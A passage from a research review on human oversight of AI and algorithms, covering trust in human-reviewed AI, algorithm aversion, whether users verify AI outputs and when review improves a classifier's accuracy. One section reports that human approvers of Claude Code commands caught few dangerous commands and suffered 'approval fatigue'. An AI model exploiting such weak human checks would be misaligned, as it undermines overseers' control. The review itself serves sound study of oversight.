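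Perceived adequacy was a mediator, an intermediate step between the source and credibility. Mediation results usually depend partly on correlation, so cause and effect are hard to separate. For example, a reader who already finds a report convincing may conclude that someone competent must have checked it. A stronger test would randomly vary what people are told about the reviewer, such as her qualifications or the time she spent on the report.

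Evidence on whether people care about a reviewer's expertise is mixed. In moderation, users rated a panel of experts above a jury of ordinary users. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people thought an AI tool for analysing political speeches was more accurate when they learned that humans had validated its results, but learning that the validators were data journalists didn't raise their ratings. One participant objected that people "cannot judge fully objectively". For political material, readers may worry more about a reviewer's bias than about their skill.

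The court experiments also show that very little review can reassure people. Perhaps they assume a judge is competent and don't ask how long she spent on a case. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. In-Mind compares a purely symbolic human reviewer to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays by phone. The picture makes the payment feel familiar but plays no part in it.

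### Do people act on it?

The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 1.06 million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default. It was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed loans before and after seeing the classifier's risk rating. The advisers had the final say and often departed from the classifier's recommendation.

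In autumn 2021, the researchers approached customers in two branches and gave them €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers made each decision twice, before and after getting advice. At least 10% of them would win a lottery and have one of their decisions paid out. The researchers randomly divided the final sample of 130 people into three groups. One group received advice from the AI, another received advice from a banker who had worked with AI, and the third received the banker's AI-assisted advice without learning that AI had been involved.

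For four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. Customers followed it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI and 79.2% when it came from a banker with AI. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points (margin of error about ±9 points), after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. The effect was clearest for riskier loans.

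Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans, so customers had no better reason to follow the banker. Following the banker more often still paid off on average because the advice was usually right, but the same extra reliance would have lost them money if the advice had been mostly wrong.

Customers followed the banker's advice about five points less often when they knew AI had been involved, but the difference wasn't significant, with a plausible range from a 13-point drop to a two-point rise. With only about 43 people per group, the study could easily have missed a loss of trust like the one in Reis and colleagues' experiments.

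Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 people to find out why the banker made a difference. They concluded that people felt more emotional trust in the banker, rather than that they expected better advice. This conclusion is less secure than the main result. Answers to the three questions about trust in the adviser's competence were not consistent with each other (a reliability score of 0.41, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers had to drop one question. With such a poor measure, the experiment may have understated the influence of trust in competence.

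Other studies found weaker effects on behaviour, or none. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* found that the source of a report made no difference to how people invested. Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 22.9% of participants when the label was a human with AI, 18.5% when it was AI and 19.3% when it was a human. Neither AI label differed significantly from the human one. Saving a link may show curiosity more than reliance, though.

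In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, how the doctor used AI also affected people's trust more than their willingness to follow advice. Every imaginary patient had a worrying result that needed action, so most people may have been inclined to follow the advice whatever they thought of the AI.

A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* may explain the bank's result. It found that people who had to act on advice strongly preferred it to come from a human, but people who only evaluated the advice did not. The bank's customers had to act, with money at stake. This explanation doesn't fit every study, since Reis and colleagues' participants only evaluated advice and still preferred the human's. The bank's customers were also in their own branch, where advice from a banker is normal.

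The table below separates the two baselines. A dash means the study didn't include that comparison. No arrangement in which AI suggested a decision earned significantly more trust than a human alone. Adding a reviewer to a fully automated system may therefore increase trust, but replacing human experts with reviewed AI is unlikely to increase it and may reduce it.

| Study | Human role | Trust compared with AI alone | Trust compared with a human alone | Behaviour or intentions |
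|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Reviews documents written by AI | Higher | Lower | — |
| Aoki | Remains in the decision loop | Higher than without this assurance | — | — |
| Chen and colleagues | Consults an algorithm but keeps final authority | Higher (fairness) | About equal (fairness) | — |
| Orbán and Stefkovics | Takes part in the decision | Higher, except for investments | — | — |
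| Reis and colleagues | Doctor revises AI's answers | No difference | Lower | Less willing to follow advice than a human's |
| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* | Supervises AI | Slightly lower (credibility) | Slightly lower (credibility) | No change in investments |
| Choi and colleagues | Doctor reviews AI's output | No clear difference (blame) | Worse (more blame) | Complaints more likely than with a doctor alone |
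| Choi and colleagues | Doctor adds AI's input to an independent assessment | Better (less blame) | About equal (blame) | Complaints less likely than with AI alone |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Doctor sees AI's diagnosis alongside the scans | — | Lower | No clear change in willingness to follow advice |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Doctor diagnoses first, then sees AI's diagnosis | — | No clear difference | No clear change in willingness to follow advice |
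| Chen and Cui | Doctor uses AI such as ChatGPT | — | Lower | Less likely to seek help |
| *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* | Doctor uses AI for diagnosis | — | Lower | Less willing to make an appointment |
| Yang and colleagues | Banker gives advice after working with AI | Higher (emotional trust, online experiment) | — | Followed advice more than AI's, with no clear difference from a banker's |

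## Are people more willing to use an algorithm when they can overrule it?

People are usually more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output, even slightly. In the best-known experiment, the share of people who staked a bonus on a statistical model rose from 32% to 76% when they could adjust its forecasts. But people's adjustments often make forecasts worse, and people can use an algorithm more without trusting it more.

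### A small power to change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had already shown that people abandon a model after seeing it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they looked for a remedy. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test (a student at the 80th percentile did better than about 80% of test takers). For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. The model used the same facts, and participants read that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

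Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles of error. Before they started, most had to choose between using the model for all 20 students and relying on their own judgement. Those who turned the model down never saw its forecasts. The researchers randomly varied what people could do with the forecasts if they chose the model. A second study, with 816 people online and smaller bonuses, varied how far they could adjust each forecast.

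| Study | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| First | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Second | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

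Of these options, replacing 10 of the 20 forecasts is the most similar to reviewing a classifier, because a reviewer can overturn a label such as "harmful" but can't adjust it by a few points.

Dietvorst and colleagues reasoned that people dislike a model because they know it will make mistakes, so they should accept it more readily if they can fix some of them. That doesn't explain the second study very well. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles would at best cut an error of 17.5 to 15.5, yet almost as many people chose to use the model with this limit as with a limit of 10. Those limited to 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. The researchers concluded that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. Alternatively, some participants may not have realized how little 2 percentiles would help.

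People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, some could choose the model's forecasts and others could choose those of a previous participant. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of experimental economics, describes similar work by Ivanova-Stenzel, in which people underused both human and AI agents that demonstrably outperformed them. Showing people how well an AI performed made them rely on it more, but rarely removed their desire for control. Some people who demand the final say may therefore object to handing over a decision to anyone, human or machine.

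In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the model and how accurate they thought it was. The answers hardly differed between the groups, even though in the first study more than twice as many people used the model when they could change it. Perhaps people needed less trust to use the model when they could step in. That may be enough for an employer who wants staff to use a good model, but it is not evidence that control raises trust.

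A third study did find a change in opinion. For ten forecasts, the researchers required half of the 818 participants to accept the model's forecasts, let a quarter adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and let a quarter adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and limiting the adjustments didn't reduce their satisfaction. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept them. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves than the other group did.

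Having control therefore seems to have made some people more willing to give it up. But people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged hadn't made any of their own, so they hadn't learned how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the main result in a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use the model, compared with 74% of those who could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

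### Choosing the ingredients

People can control an algorithm by changing its output or by having a say in how it is developed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, call the first outcome control, which includes the ability to appeal against a prediction, and the second process control. For example, a bank could give its loan officers only process control by letting them decide which facts about a borrower a model should use, but not letting them change its output for any particular borrower.

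Their full paper, *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), tested two kinds of process control. People were more willing to use a model when they could choose its training algorithm, the procedure by which it learns from data, but not when they could change its inputs. People with control over both process and outcome were no more willing to use the model than people with only one of the two.

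Few people have good grounds for preferring one training algorithm to another, so the benefit of choosing one fits the idea that token control can be enough. But then choosing the inputs should have helped too, especially since most people probably have firmer opinions about which facts matter. Control seems to help only in some forms, and nobody has convincingly explained which ones.

Cheng and Chouldechova also tried to replicate the earlier work on outcome control but only partly succeeded. They ran their experiments on Prolific and a similar website, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and warn that such studies are hard to reproduce. Bohlen and colleagues later clearly replicated the effect of outcome control on Prolific, so it is probably real, but its size may depend on who takes part.

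Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether understanding the model could replace having control over it. They showed about half their participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction. Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs did so, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But seeing some graphs once is a weak form of explanation, and the researchers didn't check whether people had studied them.

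An organisation may be able to make an algorithm more acceptable without giving users any power over it. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people on fixed pay used an algorithm more when the researchers described it as "human-augmented". If a description can have some of the same effect as control, increased use is weak evidence that a human is correcting the algorithm's decisions.

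### More use, less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova borrowed the task of predicting students' test ranks but changed the choice. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between a recommendation from the model and one from another person, with no option to rely on themselves. They read that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human recommendations within 2 percentiles of the model's. Participants chose a source four times, once before each block of five students.

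For 108 people, the recommendation they received automatically became their official forecast. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could submit it or change it by any amount. The first group chose the model over another person 66% of the time, and the second group chose it 7 percentage points more often. Dietvorst and colleagues' studies found a much larger effect, but they measured a shift from people's own judgement to an algorithm's. Here, participants could change the other person's recommendation as freely as the model's, so the 7 points measure a shift from another person's advice to the model's.

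Forecasts that people could change were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for forecasts they couldn't change. This increase in error is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small, at about 3%. People who could make changes were still more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, and the average change across all forecasts, including those they left alone, was 6.9 percentiles. But they changed the least accurate recommendations less often, and by less, than the others. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they did make a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. They also made smaller changes to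 the model's recommendations than to the other person's, although the two were nearly identical.

The task gave participants little chance of doing better than the model. They saw the same nine facts it did and never learned whether a forecast had been right. If a student from an unpromising background did brilliantly, neither could have predicted it from the profile. Sele and Chugunova say the trade-off will depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert its human monitor is and what the monitor can see. Irlenbusch describes a study of loan evaluations in which people improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information.

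Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's forecasts became more accurate when they could change the model's, so the two results appear to conflict. The main difference is what people would have done without the algorithm. Letting people change an algorithm's forecasts has a benefit, because more of them use it, and a cost, because they may make those forecasts worse. It lowers the average error if

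(extra share who use the algorithm) × (error each of them avoids by using it) > (total share who use it) × (error their changes add)

In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who relied on themselves in the second round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Switching to the model would thus reduce a person's average error by about 6.3 percentiles. In the first study, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose it from 0.32 to 0.76. Combining the two results gives an average benefit of 0.44 × 6.3, or about 2.8 percentiles per forecast. To cancel that benefit, adjustments would have to add more than 3.6 percentiles of error per forecast (2.8 ÷ 0.76) among people who chose the model.

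In the second round of the third study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.25 percentiles, about 2 more than the model alone. Those who could change each forecast by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as the model. These figures are rough, because they combine two studies and people chose their own methods in the second round. But they suggest that letting people adjust the forecasts was worth any loss of accuracy in that task, particularly when the changes were limited.

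Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between the algorithm and an equally accurate person. Switching to the algorithm therefore didn't reduce errors, and even slightly harmful changes made the results worse, so their study doesn't refute the earlier one. A hospital might gain from letting doctors overrule a good classifier if they would otherwise ignore it. Where the classifier already runs automatically, letting doctors overrule it can't increase its use, so it is worthwhile only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

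The bike study fits this account. Participants who couldn't change the model's predictions, many of whom had chosen not to use the model, were off by 128 bikes on average. Those who could change them freely were off by 100, although the model's average error was about 80. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had been able to see its predictions.

Irlenbusch argues that researchers should judge trust in AI by whether people rely on it when they should, which he calls calibrated reliance, rather than by how often they use it. By that standard, the rise from 32% to 76% was good because the model was better than most of the people who had been rejecting it, but the same rise would be a failure if the classifier were bad.

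### When correcting errors lowers trust

The people in these experiments could change an algorithm's output but didn't have to. Asking people to correct a classifier can lower their trust in it. In a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people who corrected a system for detecting faces in photos trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who didn't. This happened whether or not the system improved.

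*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) followed this up with three experiments. In the first, which reused some of the 2020 data, 107 people went through three rounds of 30 photos. The system was correct on 80% of the photos in every round. Some participants only said whether it was right. Others also had to fix its mistakes by deleting the box around something that wasn't a face or drawing one around a face it had missed.

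The researchers' explanation is that correcting an error draws attention to it and makes it easier to remember. Suppose someone reviews 90 photos, 18 of them misclassified, and takes 3 seconds to judge each photo and another 9 to correct each error. She spends half her time, 216 of 432 seconds, on the system's errors. If she only had to mark each photo right or wrong, the errors would take up a fifth of her time. A reviewer who corrects errors and judges the system by what she remembers doing will probably underestimate it.

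People might also lose trust because the system seems to ignore their corrections. Earlier research on human teams found that people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and less when the leader ignored it. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this by telling half the participants that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, and making them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did. This made no significant difference, which favours the attention explanation, though they didn't measure what people remembered or how long they spent on each error.

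In the enlarged experiment, giving feedback did not significantly lower trust or perceived accuracy, although the paper's abstract reports that it lowered both. The difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.05). The only significant effect of fixing errors was that people were more inclined to think the system had got worse over the three rounds, although it hadn't changed.

The other two experiments used a text classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80% accuracy. It also showed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants corrected the label, and some also chose a better list of words, feedback that the system would supposedly use. The rest gave no such feedback. Neither the 144 online participants nor the 94 computer science students trusted the classifier significantly less when they corrected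 more of its output.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing the box means correcting a faulty system's mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system to apply the user's judgment. If they are right, a moderator who corrects how a classifier labels satire may keep more trust in it than one who keeps restoring holiday photos it has wrongly flagged as nudity.

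They didn't test subjectivity directly, though. Unlike the face detector, the text classifier gave reasons for its decisions, and its labels were just as objective as the faces. There isn't a clear contrast in trust either, since the first of the new experiments also found no significant drop. The clearest contrast is that people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, although neither changed. But this happened in every group, including people who gave the text classifier no feedback, so correcting errors can't be the whole cause.

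How easily people can see an error may matter more. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people learned their average error after ten forecasts, but never saw the model make an obvious mistake about a particular student. The face detector's mistakes were obvious at a glance. Someone who reviews posts can often spot mistakes that easily too, and a confidence threshold means she sees more of them, because it sends her the cases the classifier is most likely to get wrong. She could come to distrust a classifier that handles the other cases well.

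### When someone else does the checking

In all of these experiments, participants reviewed the algorithm's output themselves. Someone whose post a platform has removed can't adjust the classifier's score; only a stranger working for the platform can. If people accept an algorithm because they control the outcome, a stranger's review may do little to make her accept the classifier, even if the stranger corrects far more errors than she could. But if people mainly want mistakes caught, review by a competent stranger should work just as well.

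In a 2023 poster, Xia and colleagues consider appeals to a human as a way to overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms. Being able to start an appeal gives the people affected a little control, but someone else still decides the outcome. So even if people would accept an algorithm they could adjust themselves, they might not accept one whose decisions they could only appeal.

Irlenbusch describes research by Bauer and Gill in which a human decision-maker, a stranger to the person affected, overrode an algorithm's score that the person had seen. That person saw the override as a genuine act of kindness. This suggests that a reviewer can earn goodwill by departing from the algorithm, but goodwill towards the reviewer is not the same as willingness to use the algorithm again.

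Adding one group to Dietvorst and colleagues' design would separate the two motives. Some participants would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles, and the added group would be told that a trained stranger could make those adjustments for them. If the added group chose the model about as often as people who could adjust it themselves, they would be willing to leave the checking to someone else. If they chose it as rarely as people who had to accept every forecast, human review by a stranger would be a poor substitute for having the final say.

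## Do people who intend to verify AI outputs do so?

Many people say they check AI outputs themselves, but records of clicks and approvals suggest that a lot of outputs get little or no checking. In two recent experiments, telling people to stay sceptical or making them decide first didn't clearly make them better at rejecting wrong answers.

### Reference photos, charts and other birders

For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten and said they trusted it, but they didn't accept every answer. Some compared details such as bill shape in their photo and the app's reference photos. Others looked for a bird after the app had identified its song, or asked more experienced birders online.

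Users were more suspicious when the app named a bird species rare in the area, or one that even experts struggle to tell apart from others. Four users disregarded any identification they couldn't confirm.

Three others knew too little about birds to check. If the app misidentified a bird that was out of sight, one of them said, "I have no way to know that." The people who most need a classifier often have the most trouble checking it. Blind people can face the same difficulty with apps that describe photos. The 11 blind participants in *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wanted ways to verify the answers when the stakes were high.

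The birders also considered two imaginary situations. One user would recommend the app to a vet treating an unidentified sick bird, but wanted a "triple check" of its answer. In a game show with money at stake, some would use the app if short of time and would otherwise consult a field guide or other birders. Higher stakes seem to make people want to check more, though less so under time pressure.

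Interviews capture only the checks people remember and choose to mention. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) logged what 22 people did as they checked claims in an article about films against a dataset of 1,724 films. Participants could ask an AI for a verdict, chat with it, search the data themselves or draw their own charts. Thirteen let the AI begin but made the decision themselves. On 55 occasions, a participant drew a chart after the AI had given its verdict.

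The researchers had planted six claims in the article and compared 79 of the participants' verdicts on them with the AI's:

| Type of claim | Participants right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| True | 42 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Misleading | 15 of 29 | 12 of 29 |
| Impossible to verify from the data | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 60 of 79 (76%) | 56 of 79 (71%) |

The checking produced a net gain of four correct verdicts. Participants still misjudged about half of the misleading claims, mostly by accepting them as true, although their confidence across all verdicts averaged 6.35 out of 7. The AI was GPT-4.1, now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to how current tools perform.

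The conditions were also unusually good for checking, since participants knew the study was about verification and had the data in front of them, and most were used to working with charts. One participant who found charting "too much of a mental task" used AI tools instead. Thinh and colleagues observe that people in this position relied on tools they trusted less, because the alternative was too hard.

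### Trust in unchecked output

Some people are willing to use AI outputs without checking them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, tried software that uses AI to find research papers and write a review of them. The software pauses at several points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Trust was low for 19 of them, neutral for 22 and high for 22.

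Islam and colleagues caution that the ratings don't show that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the ones built into the software. The researchers also didn't test the summaries' accuracy, so high trust may have been reasonable.

About 70% of participants also wanted more opportunities to intervene, so at least 25 people must have wanted this even though their trust in unchecked output wasn't low. Perhaps they wanted the option to check without having to do so every time. The software makes that easy, because a user can pass each checkpoint with a single click without reading anything.

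Code reviewers are more guarded. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who review software changes before a project adopts them. Of these reviewers, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. If they couldn't resolve a doubt about part of a change in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More reviewers also said they run or inspect tests on AI-written code (65.0%) than on human-written code (52.1%).

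The survey relied on reviewers' own reports of their checking and did not observe it. Each question about AI-written changes appeared on the same page as a matching question about human-written ones, which encourages people to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Other studies cited by Rahman and colleagues found that many changes written by AI agents get no human review.

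### Clicks, searches and approvals

Survey estimates of how many people check AI outputs vary widely. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said they cross-check AI outputs against outside sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content. It also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trust outputs without checking them.

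These surveys had different samples, but the question is also vague, since someone who looks up one answer a month can truthfully say that she checks. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking to a moderate degree, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. High stakes prompted 38.9% of them to check.

Observed rates of checking are closer to the low end of these estimates. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people used the sources that chatbots cite, ChatGPT's users looked at references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users remained highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. Some users may have already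 known the answer, so they could have checked the output without clicking on a reference.

A more useful measure is whether people check more when the AI is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which, without any display of the AI's uncertainty, participants did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. One display, which broke the uncertainty down by the relations stated in an answer, helped. With it, participants made about twice as many web searches when the answer was wrong, but they still clicked on links for only 20% of wrong answers, compared with 12% of right ones.

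Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe, and someone who read every one might approve just as many.

In a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, according to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic used the comparison to justify letting software do most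 of the approving, so it had an interest in the result.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is less likely with a routine command.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

If people fail to check AI outputs, a warning might help. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested this in four small experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted unfamiliar geometric shapes into two types, and others tried to tell real photos from AI-generated images. Each task ran once in a laboratory and once online. Everyone first did the task alone, then returned on another day to judge 216 images with advice they thought came from an AI.

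The researchers scripted the AI's advice to be right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. All participants learned beforehand that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. One group was simply encouraged to use its classifications. The other group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

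The study measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The table shows how much each group's score changed with advice.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Images with correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Images with wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They may have resisted wrong advice slightly better, but that difference could easily be chance. The instruction therefore increased underreliance and did little, if anything, to reduce overreliance. The abstract's conclusion that the instruction worsened performance is a little strong for an overall gap of 0.04. The sceptical group did better in one of the four experiments, and the other three showed no effect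 or a slight disadvantage.

The mix of correct and incorrect advice helps explain the result. Scepticism helps only if people can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The AI was right 80% of the time on average across the nine blocks, so someone who became equally doubtful of every answer would doubt four correct answers for each wrong one.

The article's results and conclusion report that trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse, though not clearly until accuracy had dropped below 75%. The abstract instead reports that trust rose. When the advice improved again, performance returned to its earlier level, but trust didn't recover. People seem to have kept using the advice much as before while trusting it less.

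Many chatbots similarly warn that their answers may be wrong. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance. That disclaimer stayed visible throughout, whereas the sceptical group read their instruction only at the start. A constant reminder may work better, unless people learn to ignore it the way they ignore permission prompts.

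### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people form their own opinion first, so they can compare it with the AI's. Spillner and colleagues tested this in their experiment on predicting which students would drop out. One group of 146 participants had to commit to a prediction before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. The other 152 saw the AI's prediction straight away.

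In their abstract, Spillner and colleagues report no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance. But in their detailed results, people who decided first accepted wrong advice significantly more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the other group. They also spent longer on the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

Their first answers were right 67% of the time. Across both groups, final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI's accuracy. Participants would have done just as well by accepting every prediction without looking at the students' records.

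Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Perhaps trying the case alone showed them how hard it was. Participants also didn't find out during the task whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when to keep their own answer.

Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with contrary results. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance. In the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Radiologists have expert knowledge, so deciding first may help only people whose first opinion is good. Patients who feel reassured when a doctor makes a diagnosis before looking at the AI's may therefore be right only if the doctor is experienced.

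### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check can be sensible. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI. If she uses the AI, checking its output takes effort, as does redoing the task when she finds an error. A quick look catches obvious errors with little effort, but deeper checks, such as recalculating a result or consulting an expert, take more and more.

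Adding a cost for errors that she misses gives a simple rule. A check is worthwhile if

error rate × share of errors caught × (cost of an uncaught error − cost of redoing the task) > cost of the check

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a check catches 80% of the AI's errors. The table gives the average time per task in minutes, assuming that the worker makes no mistakes when doing it by hand.

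| AI's error rate | Time to check | Cost of an uncaught error | AI, unchecked | AI, checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | **20.8** | 60 |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 5 hours | **15** | 15.4 | 60 |
| 10% | 55 minutes | 15 hours | 90 | 77.8 | **60** |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 50 hours | 300 | 74.8 | **60** |

In the top row, checking is the best option. Halving the error rate makes it slightly better to skip the check. The worker should do the task herself if checking takes nearly as long as the task and mistakes are serious, or if the stakes are so high that she can't accept a check that misses a fifth of errors.

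Some AI outputs take much more effort to check than others. A birder can compare two photos in seconds, but someone testing a statistical claim may have to redo the analysis. One in five of the code reviewers said they verify difficult logic in AI-written changes by rewriting at least part of it, which uses up some of the time the AI saved. According to *Alignment Debt*, people with poor internet connections check slightly less than others, probably because looking something up needs the same connection.

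Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. With the 10-minute check in the example, an error rate of 10% makes checking worthwhile if an uncaught error would waste at least about 3 hours. At an error rate of 1%, that threshold rises to about 22 hours. Users of a very accurate system may be right to check less, but they will miss more of the errors that remain. They also rarely know the error rate for their own kind of question, so they can't work out when checking is worthwhile.

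The person who checks an AI output often isn't the one harmed if it is wrong. A moderator with a quota saves a few seconds by confirming a flag without reading the post, but if the flag is wrong, the author loses the post. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the moderator even though it may be worse overall. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a related problem for readers of scientific papers. An author lays out an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Even a small aid to checking, such as a link from each statement to its evidence, therefore saves effort for every later reader. Users of the literature review software asked for such links.

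## Does human review make a classifier's decisions better?

Even reviewers who check every output carefully can make a classifier's decisions worse, because they sometimes change correct outputs. In experiments, a person with an AI's help usually makes better decisions than a person alone, but worse decisions than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Reviewers are more likely to improve on a classifier when they are better at the task or have information it lacks.

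### Corrections and new mistakes

Let a be the classifier's accuracy. A reviewer with the final say corrects a share c of its wrong outputs and wrongly changes a share f of its right ones, so f is her rate of underreliance and 1 − c her rate of overreliance. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the right outputs she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong outputs she corrects. Review raises accuracy only if

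(1 − a)c > af

Suppose a classifier classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a reviewer corrects 50 of its 100 mistakes. If she also wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs, she adds 45 mistakes, and accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.905. If she wrongly changes 10% of them, she adds 90 mistakes, and accuracy falls to 0.86. She catches 50 errors in both cases, so counting caught errors isn't enough to tell whether her review improves accuracy.

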